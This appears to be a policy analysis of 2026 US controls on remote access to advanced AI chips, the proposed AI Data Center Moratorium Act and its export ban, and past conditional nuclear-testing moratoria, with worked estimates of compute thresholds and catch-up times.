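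The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes. The countries include China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Iraq and Nicaragua, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

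TPP measures a chip's peak speed by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with the 758th H100 it makes available to the listed companies.

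| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These are small numbers for a leading developer. If each H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, or about 400 trillion operations a second, 758 of them would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. They would need more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company held just below the chip threshold could still train smaller models or serve a modest number of users.

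A Chinese company could rent from more than one data centre. BIS counts separate sites together if they share computing resources and workloads as a unified whole. A company that split a training run between Johor and Jakarta would probably meet that test and exceed the threshold. If it used 700 H100s in each city for unrelated projects, it might stay below the threshold in both.

The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video app can therefore use American chips in Thailand to choose which clips to show, but the exemption doesn't cover a chatbot. The National Law Review points out that the rule as written also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips inside them, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia without triggering this control.

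### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier now has to find out whom a data centre serves and who owns or controls those customers. If a Thai data centre refuses to tell Nvidia, American law presumes that Nvidia knows of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. The supplier also has to check customers that the rule does not list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a permitted customer that rents chips and then trains a model for a Chinese company, which also counts towards the threshold.

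The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre that served only Japanese customers starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese one, the change counts as a transfer and needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to keep them.

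BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of this business. On its reading, suppliers needed a licence if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power, however small the centre was. For example, they would have needed one for a centre with 600 H100s that rented 400 of them to a Chinese company. Those 400 chips provide only about 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but they make up two-thirds of the centre's capacity. BIS has told companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

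Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". BIS's earlier positions give good reason to contest them. It had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, since the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS can impose every part of the new rule without that law, so a court may strike down some of the controls.

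### Five new licence countries and the United Arab Emirates

Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS chose these countries because it considers chips sent there more likely to be diverted to prohibited users. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

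The conditions apply to governments as well as companies. The National Law Review reports that BIS, when deciding on a licence, considers how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American officials. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. This suggests that conditions on chip access can influence another country's laws, although Malaysia may have had its own reasons to want the information.

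The United States has treated the United Arab Emirates more leniently. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in force since 10 July, keeps the licence requirement for AI chips but exempts the Emirati government, two Emirati companies and a list of American ones. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names the Emirati companies as G42 and Core42 and says the American ones include Amazon, Apple and xAI. The Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again.

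BIS justified the exemptions by citing the UAE's work against diversion and its military help against Iran. According to the Fudan University essay, the UAE also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, accepted American security conditions and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. Even if all of these were B200s, their combined TPP would be about 105 times the 12 million threshold.

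The UAE's privileges don't allow it to pass all this computing power on to China. The July rule leaves in place the controls that depend on how a company uses a chip, including the new data-centre control. As the two rules are worded, G42 can buy chips to serve most customers without a licence, but needs one if it gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP.

### Direct sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling some chips directly to China. Since 15 January 2026, the bureau has reviewed applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but better memory. Newer chips such as the B200 are too powerful to qualify.

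An exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips. For each product, such as the H200, its total shipments to China and Macau can be at most half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access.

Under these policies, a Chinese company may find it easier to get H200s at home than abroad. BIS reviews applications case by case if the chips are for a data centre in Shenzhen, but presumes denial if they are for the company's own data centre in Malaysia. The 200,000 chips in the example would also be more than 260 times the threshold at which renting chips abroad requires a licence. This difference has some logic, since BIS can count direct sales and limit them to older chips, while a foreign data centre might offer the newest ones. Still, the two policies work against each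 other if the aim is to limit China's total computing power.

Critics think the January policy is too permissive. The Fudan University essay cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, who argued that BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and that the sales could greatly increase a rival's stock of computing power. The essay also presents the counterargument that cutting China off entirely might speed up its development of substitutes, whereas limited sales of older chips could keep its companies dependent and a step behind.

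Both arguments could be right over different periods. More H200s would help Chinese developers immediately, while the effect on Chinese chipmakers would take years to appear. The January rule made sales possible but did not guarantee them, because BIS can still refuse any application and Beijing can still encourage companies to buy domestic chips.

### Preventing diversion is different from requiring safety

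American chip rules are mostly about who gets computing power and whether they might pass it on. A condition on AI safety would cover how a buyer develops and releases its models. It might require a developer to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and, if so, to fix the problem before release.

The January 2026 rule for China requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips and confirm that their speed and memory match the licence application. The laboratory doesn't examine any AI model that the buyer trains with the chips, so the tests don't assess model safety.

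The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came somewhat closer to regulating safety because it treated a capable model as dangerous in itself. But it restricted where the weights could go and did not require the developer to make the model safe. The security conditions for data centres were similarly meant to stop theft and misuse by adversaries. Protection against theft improves safety, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it does not stop an owner from deliberately releasing a dangerous model.

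The published conditions for the UAE concern chip diversion and military cooperation, and the reported ones add investment and the removal of Huawei equipment. None requires Emirati developers to test their models. An Emirati company could therefore buy American chips without doing any safety testing, while a Chinese company would not get better access by testing its models as carefully as any American developer.

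The controls may therefore preserve an American lead in the AI race but do little to make AI regulation reciprocal. China can't get more chips by passing stricter safety laws, so the controls give it no reason to pass them.

### How a safety condition could work

Trager and colleagues' certification system and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would link chip access to safety rules, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would tie chip exports to other countries' AI laws. All three rely on governments to adopt common rules.

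BIS could also put a safety condition in a licence for an individual data centre. Suppose it approved 10,000 H100s for a centre in Malaysia on condition that customers who trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP let an outside evaluator test it before release. At 40% of peak speed, as assumed earlier, a customer would need all 10,000 chips for about 29 days to reach that level. With a tenth of the chips, the customer would need more than nine months.

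The operator would notice such a customer because it has to bill for the chips. Under the November rule, suppliers already need to see evidence of the data centre's customer checks. BIS could also ask for records of computing time and compare them with the centre's electricity use and the models its customers release.

This would work less well if a developer trained in several places. Three operators might each see a third of the computation and conclude that the customer was below the limit. To catch this, they would have to report large customers to a shared register, which would hold commercially sensitive information about developers in many countries. Even then, a developer could hide the connection by renting through subsidiaries.

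As with a border charge, checking the quality of the safety tests would be harder than measuring the computation, and a foreign developer might distrust an evaluator chosen by the US government. The risk of losing access to chips would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but someone would still have to judge whether the model was safe.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. Location checks could reveal that an operator had moved chips out of an approved data centre, but not whether a customer there was training a dangerous model. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes the bill's tracking requirements as impractical.

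A bigger obstacle is that the United States has no general federal law requiring its own developers to run such tests. If BIS imposed them only on exported chips, a developer in Kuala Lumpur would face stricter rules than one in Texas, and American companies could avoid the condition by training at home. Foreign governments would see this as protection for American developers rather than a safety measure. To make a credible offer, the United States would first have to apply the same test to developers at home.

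### Smuggling, substitutes and resentful allies

The threat to withhold chips only works if buyers have no other way to get them, or something almost as good. Smuggling is one possibility. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips with the company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have been sent to China. The Fudan University essay describes how Megaspeed bought chips through Malaysian subsidiaries and rented out the computing power to foreign customers.

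High chip imports into Southeast Asia don't measure smuggling, because Malaysia's imports would rise whether a data centre there rented its chips to a Chinese company or a trader shipped them on to Shenzhen. Renting was more attractive than smuggling while it seemed legal, so some of the demand may turn to smugglers now that BIS restricts it.

The essay argues that the United States cannot fully block remote access to AI chips because users can hide behind virtual private networks and complicated routing. This is true of small users, but a large user has to sign a contract and pay a large bill. At $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month. A large customer can hide its owner behind a shell company more easily than it can hide its size, so BIS depends heavily on foreign data centres to investigate ownership honestly.

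Chinese chips are the main legal substitute. Chinese companies rented American chips abroad, which suggests that domestic chips were too few or not good enough. This also weakens Microsoft's warning that Tier Two countries would quickly turn to China, since a country short of good chips has few to export. But the shortage could ease within a few years, and the November rule gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from domestic chipmakers.

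BIS is also trying to slow that change. A Chinese company can design its own AI chip and have it made outside China by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to show that such chips fall outside the controls. The rule also affects companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's lawyers expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved, because Israel is not among the countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized".

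Washington also faces complaints that it uses chips to control its allies. In March 2026 journalists revealed a draft BIS rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Buyers of more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had to obtain security guarantees from their government and invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, accepted that such controls could limit the technology's spread but worried that the administration wanted them for leverage over allies "rather than for security". BIS withdrew the draft within days.

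### A Chinese reading of the controls

In the March 2026 Fudan University essay, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao describe the controls as a way for the United States to turn its technological advantage into political power and income. In their account, the Biden administration's approach was mostly defensive, while the Trump administration treats access to chips as something to trade for investment and political alignment. American inspectors could demand commercial secrets from a European data centre, which would increasingly come under American authority.

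They expect this to backfire because countries that resent American control would develop their own technology, dividing the world into an American camp and a separate one. Microsoft also thinks excessive controls would drive customers away, but it wants those customers to stay with American suppliers.

The deal with the UAE supports their point about investment, because $1.4 trillion for American projects does nothing to stop chips from being diverted. Their account of the withdrawn draft is weaker evidence, since it relies on leaks and the White House disowned the proposal. They also say little about why Washington would worry about Chinese military use of AI. Even so, their essay shows how an American safety condition might look from China. If Washington offered chips in return for safety tests, many Chinese readers would probably suspect another attempt to obtain secrets or slow a competitor.

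### Frequent changes of policy

A foreign government deciding whether to accept American conditions also has to consider how long they will last.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issues the Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licences and caps |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends for a year its restrictions on companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones |
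| January 2026 | BIS relaxes its policy on selling H200s to China |
| March 2026 | BIS withdraws a draft rule requiring licences worldwide |
| July 2026 | BIS exempts the Emirati government and approved companies from licences |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds five licence countries |

In November 2025, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year (JD Supra, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The suspension let subsidiaries of blacklisted companies trade more freely unless they were on a list themselves. A year later, BIS was telling chip suppliers to investigate who owned a data centre's customers.

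Only the first of these changes came from the Biden administration, so elections don't explain the rest. The Trump administration is divided over how far to restrict exports. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule with the unusual statement that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers take this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. Officials who opposed the rule could later try to weaken it by granting licenses generously.

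These reversals would be a particular problem for a safety condition. Malaysia might spend two years passing an AI law and training inspectors in return for easier access to chips, only for a new rule to take the access away or give it to everyone. Congress could make an offer more durable by writing it into a statute, which BIS could not withdraw alone. One bill, the GAIN AI Act, would take some decisions away from BIS by barring exports of powerful chips until chipmakers had met American demand. It would protect American buyers from shortages, but it would not reward any country for regulating AI.

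## The 2026 US bill joining a data-centre moratorium to a chip export ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a wide-ranging AI law. It would also deny American chips to countries that don't regulate AI, giving them a reason to do so.

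### Which data centres would stop

The Senate version of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would forbid companies from starting or continuing to build AI data centres, or upgrading existing ones. Centres already operating could keep running.

A site counts as an AI data centre if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid-cooled hardware or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. If an Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 20 megawatts could power about 14,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 20 days.

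Asterisk's critique of the bill, *Pausing isn't policy*, objects that this definition also covers sites for video streaming or online banking. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025. The objection is fair, but a test based only on use would be easy to evade, since a company could claim to be building a centre for streaming and later fill it with AI work. Inspectors can also check power and cooling much more easily than software.

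### What Congress must pass to end the moratorium

The moratorium has no end date. To end it, Congress would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. It would also have to ensure that workers benefit from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public.

Data centres built after the moratorium must also create union jobs, and they must not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. Affected communities must be able to reject them. One of the new laws must expressly end the moratorium.

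These conditions would bind Congress only politically, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. They would matter more abroad, where they would determine which countries could buy American hardware.

### The export clause

From the day the bill became law, the commerce secretary would have to ban certain exports to every country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to the safeguards the bill requires of Congress. The ban would cover semiconductors and products that contain them, such as computers and networking equipment, if the buyer would use them in an AI data centre or to train or run AI models at scale. Like the existing chip rules, it would cover re-exports and transfers abroad.

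Press accounts differ on this clause. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* describes a ban on exporting AI chips to other countries until the protections are in place, which could mean American or foreign protections. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report that Sanders's office reposted, describes a ban on exports to any country without such protections, including China. The second account is closer to the bill, under which only a country's own laws can exempt it from the export ban. The ban would therefore continue even after Congress had ended the moratorium at home.

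The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), may have added to the confusion. It describes the ban as limited to "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware" and as requiring foreign laws against "existential risks", but neither phrase is in the export clause. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted the summary's wording of the moratorium as the bill's text.

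Probably no country would qualify on the first day, so Britain, Japan and the EU could lose their supply of American AI hardware along with China. The EU AI Act makes developers test their most capable models but does not require the Commission to approve them before release. China already requires security assessments for some public AI services, but to qualify it would also need comparable rules on subsidies, union jobs and local consent.

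A country that did pass such laws could buy American chips and build new data centres while the American moratorium continued, because the bill doesn't require foreign governments to stop construction. If France qualified before Congress acted, a company could expand in Marseille but not in Texas. This would pressure Congress to finish its own law, but also give American developers a reason to move abroad.

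### Present status

The bill has made little progress. *US SB4214* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, showed no action on the Senate version between its introduction and the end of August. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House version went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs, according to its U.S. Congress record.

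The November midterms improved the bill's prospects in the House. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming Democratic members called for its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) had reported in July that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, was threatening a national moratorium if his party won the House. Pallone wanted either guardrails for AI or a halt to construction, so he may see the moratorium mainly as a way to force a deal.

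The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the bill will expire with it unless both chambers pass it first. Supporters could reintroduce it, but President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the bill divides even Democrats.

### How the two halves fit together

The sponsors claim that the export ban "will stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build a catastrophic AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The moratorium would slow the United States, which leads the race, and the export ban would slow the countries behind it. Those countries could regain their supply of chips by passing comparable laws.

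The export ban also makes it harder for development to move abroad. With a moratorium alone, Microsoft could ship the chips it had planned to use in Virginia to a new data centre in Norway. Under the bill, it could do so only if Norway had comparable laws.

China has less to lose from the bill than most countries, because American rules already deny it the best chips. The bill would mainly stop sales to China of older chips such as the H200, and new chip shipments to the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies* reports that Beijing was slow to approve H200 imports and was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Beijing is therefore unlikely to rewrite its labour and environmental laws to get American ones.

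Asterisk similarly objects that the United States should not use up a narrow lead pressing its labour and environmental priorities on unwilling partners. A condition limited to safety testing would appeal more to partners. Officials could also judge whether a country met it more easily than whether its union rules were comparable.

### Would the bill disarm the United States?

Critics in both parties say a moratorium would disarm the United States in a race with China, NOTUS reports. In an interview on the day of the announcement, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the idea "idiocy" and predicted that China would "move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). His quoted remarks address a moratorium in general, not the export ban.

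Some people who fear advanced AI make the same objection. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay written before the bill came out, argues that a moratorium in one country wouldn't slow China. It also argues that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it would be better for laboratories with safety researchers in a country with a free press to do it. The essay calls for a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with international monitoring of data centres. It warns that the campaign for a moratorium could set back the movement for such a treaty, because the public associates data-centre moratoriums with other issues.

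The export ban is the sponsors' direct answer to the charge of disarmament. Sanders added a diplomatic answer in September, when he said that a pause could not "just happen in the United States alone" and called on President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an AI treaty, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). He pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their political differences. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued at the same event that adopting guardrails first would show that the United States was serious about a deal.

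The bill does not make American restraint depend on such a deal. Its findings cite AI company leaders who would support a slowdown if others did too, but the moratorium would continue even if China sped up. The United States would have to rely on its lead and on the export ban to preserve that lead while it waited for China to agree.

### How large is the lead?

Recent estimates put the lead at less than a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 4 months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, but its estimate covered only cyber tasks. Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure for a Chinese company was around six months.

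These figures measure different things. Many, but not all, leading open models are Chinese, and a Chinese developer might keep its best model private. A model that is 5 months behind at finding software flaws could be further behind at scientific research. American developers also use models internally before releasing them, so their real lead could be longer than outsiders can measure.

The estimates also come from a period when both sides were making progress. Followers could study American releases and learn which methods worked, so their past lag doesn't show how fast they would advance without a leader to follow.

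### How much time the export ban would buy

If the United States has a 6-month lead and its developers stop completely, a follower that keeps its former speed catches up in 6 months. If the export ban slows the follower to 70% of that speed, catching up takes 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 months, so the ban adds about 2.6 months.

The table shows how many months the follower needs with other leads and speeds.

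| Lead when the leader stops | Follower at full speed | At 70% | At 50% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8.6 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 months | 7 | 10 | 14 | 28 |

If Congress took two years to agree on the required safeguards, export controls would have to slow the follower to a quarter of its former speed just to keep it from overtaking the leader. That is a lot to expect of controls on one input, especially when the follower already makes some of its own chips.

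The delay would be shorter if the follower had a large stock of chips, because chips last for years and an export ban doesn't switch them off. If the follower could keep its full speed for 3 months before shortages slowed it to 70%, it would catch up in about 7.3 months. If its stock lasted 6 months, the ban would cause no delay. Smuggling would shorten the delay too, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that chips still reach banned countries through unauthorised channels. The bill also doesn't prohibit foreign companies from renting chips already installed in Malaysia or Virginia.

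Domestic production would matter more over a longer period. If Chinese factories gradually made up for the lost imports, so that the follower's speed rose steadily from 70% to 100% over a year, the follower would catch up in about 7.6 months instead of 8.6. The difference is small because the factories would make up for only about a third of the lost speed, on average, during those months. But the bill's export ban could last for many years, and Asterisk argues that sustained controls encourage countries to develop efficient chips and independent supply chains. The threat to withhold American chips might have little force by the time of a later pause.

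Copying could shorten or lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. A follower can train its own model on the answers of a more capable one, which is often cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. If this cut the remaining gap from 6 months to 3, a follower at 70% speed would close it in about 4.3 months. But a follower that depended on new American releases would slow down once they stopped. At 40% of its former speed, it would need 15 months to close the full 6-month gap.

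The bill does not address copying, since it controls hardware but not models. The government could restrict models separately. American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

### Existing data centres would keep running

The 8.6-month example assumes that American development stops, but the moratorium on building data centres would not stop it. American developers could still train new models in their existing centres and use those models internally without federal approval. They could also shift computing power from customers to training. A company that used 40% of its chips for training and research could increase that work by half by raising the share to 60%.

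Donald Kimball argues in an opinion article that a moratorium wouldn't slow AI development, because AI depends on chips and models as well as data centres. He is right that improvement would continue, but it would probably be slower. Suppose that better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and that American computing power would also have tripled each year without the moratorium. After a year, developers would have the equivalent of nine times as much computation without the moratorium, but only three times as much with it. If each tripling produces an equal step in capability, the moratorium would halve the speed of their progress.

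The follower now has to catch a leader that is still moving. If the lead is *L* months, the follower moves at a fraction *f* of its former speed and the leader at a fraction *g* of its own, the follower catches up in

*L* / (*f* − *g*)

months. With a 6-month lead and *g* at 0.5, a follower at full speed catches up in 12 months and one at 70% in 30 months. The export ban buys 18 months, compared with only 2.6 if American developers stop completely. If it slowed the follower to 50% as well, the follower would never catch up.

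These results depend heavily on the leader's speed. Improving methods takes experiments, which also need chips, so fixed computing power might slow American developers to 40% or less. They might exceed 50% if they could install newer chips in existing buildings. Replacing an H100 with a B200 more than doubles the peak speed per chip, although the B200 also uses more electricity. The bill forbids "upgrading" without defining it, so a court might have to decide whether that covers replacing chips.

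The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China, and the bill would leave all of it in use. The charge that the bill would disarm the United States is therefore exaggerated, at least for the first year or two. The sponsors also exaggerate when they call the bill a pause in AI development. The bill would make it harder to train models too large for today's data centres, but any dangerous model that today's centres can train would remain legal.

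Sanders's later bill, which he and Casar presented in September 2026, would restrict development itself. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill would cover training in existing data centres, but it would also make American developers stop while their rivals continued, so the 8.6-month calculation fits it much better. Its international provisions are looser than the March bill's automatic export ban. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), American policy would be to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls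 to prevent superintelligence.

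## Nuclear test and climate pledges conditional on other states

The Sanders moratorium would bind the United States whatever China did. Other pledges of restraint have depended on how rival states acted. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1985 and asked the United States to follow. Congress passed a conditional test ban in 1992, and in 2007 the EU offered a deeper cut in greenhouse-gas emissions if other countries made similar efforts.

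### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

On 29 July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would expire on 1 January 1986 unless the United States stopped testing too. Gorbachev did not mention inspections in the statement, which the Soviet envoy Safronchuk (1985) circulated at the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

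The United States kept testing. The Soviet Union could have resumed in January under its own terms, but Gorbachev extended the halt to 31 March, then to 6 August and finally to 1 January 1987. More than seven months in, he said his country had "paid a certain price", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The Reagan Library's *Gorbachev Extends Testing Moratorium, Hedges on Summit*, an American analysis of one extension, concluded that Moscow thought the political benefits outweighed the military risks.

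Washington refused because it saw problems in monitoring Soviet compliance and planned to update its own weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control*. It had also said it needed tests to catch up with Soviet advances (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Better inspections could have dealt only with the monitoring problem. Gorbachev said in November 1985 that he might accept some international verification, and in 1986 Soviet scientists let an American environmental group install seismometers near their main test site. The Reagan administration still refused. In terms of the two-country game, it thought testing was the better choice whether or not the Soviet Union tested, so a promise of Soviet restraint could not change its decision.

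The United States had carried out 24 tests during the Soviet moratorium by December 1986, four of them unannounced, according to a Soviet statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986). Soviet officials said they would resume testing in 1987 if the United States tested again, according to a press-conference record at Digital Commonwealth, a Massachusetts archive. The United States next tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February. The Soviet Union had gone almost 19 months without a test, and the United States had not limited its own testing in return.

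### The American law of 1992

Moscow halted testing again as the Cold War ended. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990, and a formal moratorium took effect in autumn 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). This time Congress responded, and in June 1992 the House voted 237–167 for a one-year halt to U.S. testing, which would end if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested.

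Two months later, the Senate voted 68–26 for a longer measure by Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell. The text Hatfield offered, printed in the Senate record, allowed no tests before 1 July 1993. From then until 30 September 1996, the government could conduct at most 15 tests, mainly on warheads with new safety features, and Congress could block each year's plan. All underground tests would then stop. President George H. W. Bush had threatened a veto, but that October he signed the spending bill containing the measure.

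Hatfield's original text had no exception for foreign tests, but later versions did. LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*, an environmental group's summary of the Senate vote, describes an exception for a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. The enacted law had a much broader exception. It banned tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point the ban is lifted, as the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) still provides. The clause doesn't name anyone to decide whether a foreign test has occurred, and it has no procedure for restoring the ban.

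### Tests by China, India, Pakistan and North Korea

President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993. He gave up plans for nine tests and said the United States would not resume unless another country tested first, according to Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993). China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations for possible tests, but the United States carried out none of the 15 that the law allowed.

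China's last announced test was on 29 July 1996, two months before the law's trigger took effect. In June, two senators had proposed loosening the coming ban. The Clinton administration objected that this could disrupt negotiations on a global treaty just as China, the only country still testing, was about to stop. It also argued that preparing a test would take a year or more, so there would be time to change the law if a warhead developed a fault, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996).

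The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature that September. It can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Any one of these states can keep the CTBT from taking effect, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by countries with two-thirds of world consumption. The US Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, by 51 votes to 48.

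India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which lifted the American ban on testing. Pakistan tested later that month, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992.

### Why American restraint outlasted the condition

The end of the ban allowed presidents to test, but they had little reason to. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, more than any other country. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in 2025 that new American tests would let Russia and China resume theirs and catch up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Losey reported in *Experts* (2025) that other experts agreed.

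The government also had a substitute for nuclear tests. Since 1993 it has used computer models and subcritical experiments, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction, to check that its weapons work. It had run 34 of these experiments by May 2024. That August, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, saw "no technical reasons" to test.

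The law's condition was also broader than America's military concerns. A North Korean nuclear test met the condition but did little to change the balance between the American arsenal and those of Russia and China, which were not openly testing.

American restraint therefore seems to have depended more on self-interest than on the law's condition. A halt tends to preserve a country's existing lead. In 1985 the Reagan administration refused to halt tests, saying the United States was behind, while later administrations thought it was ahead and found they could easily do without tests.

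### The October 2025 order and secret tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and does so in many ways that don't involve an explosion. Some observers thought Trump meant missile tests, and later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary did not make clear what he meant.

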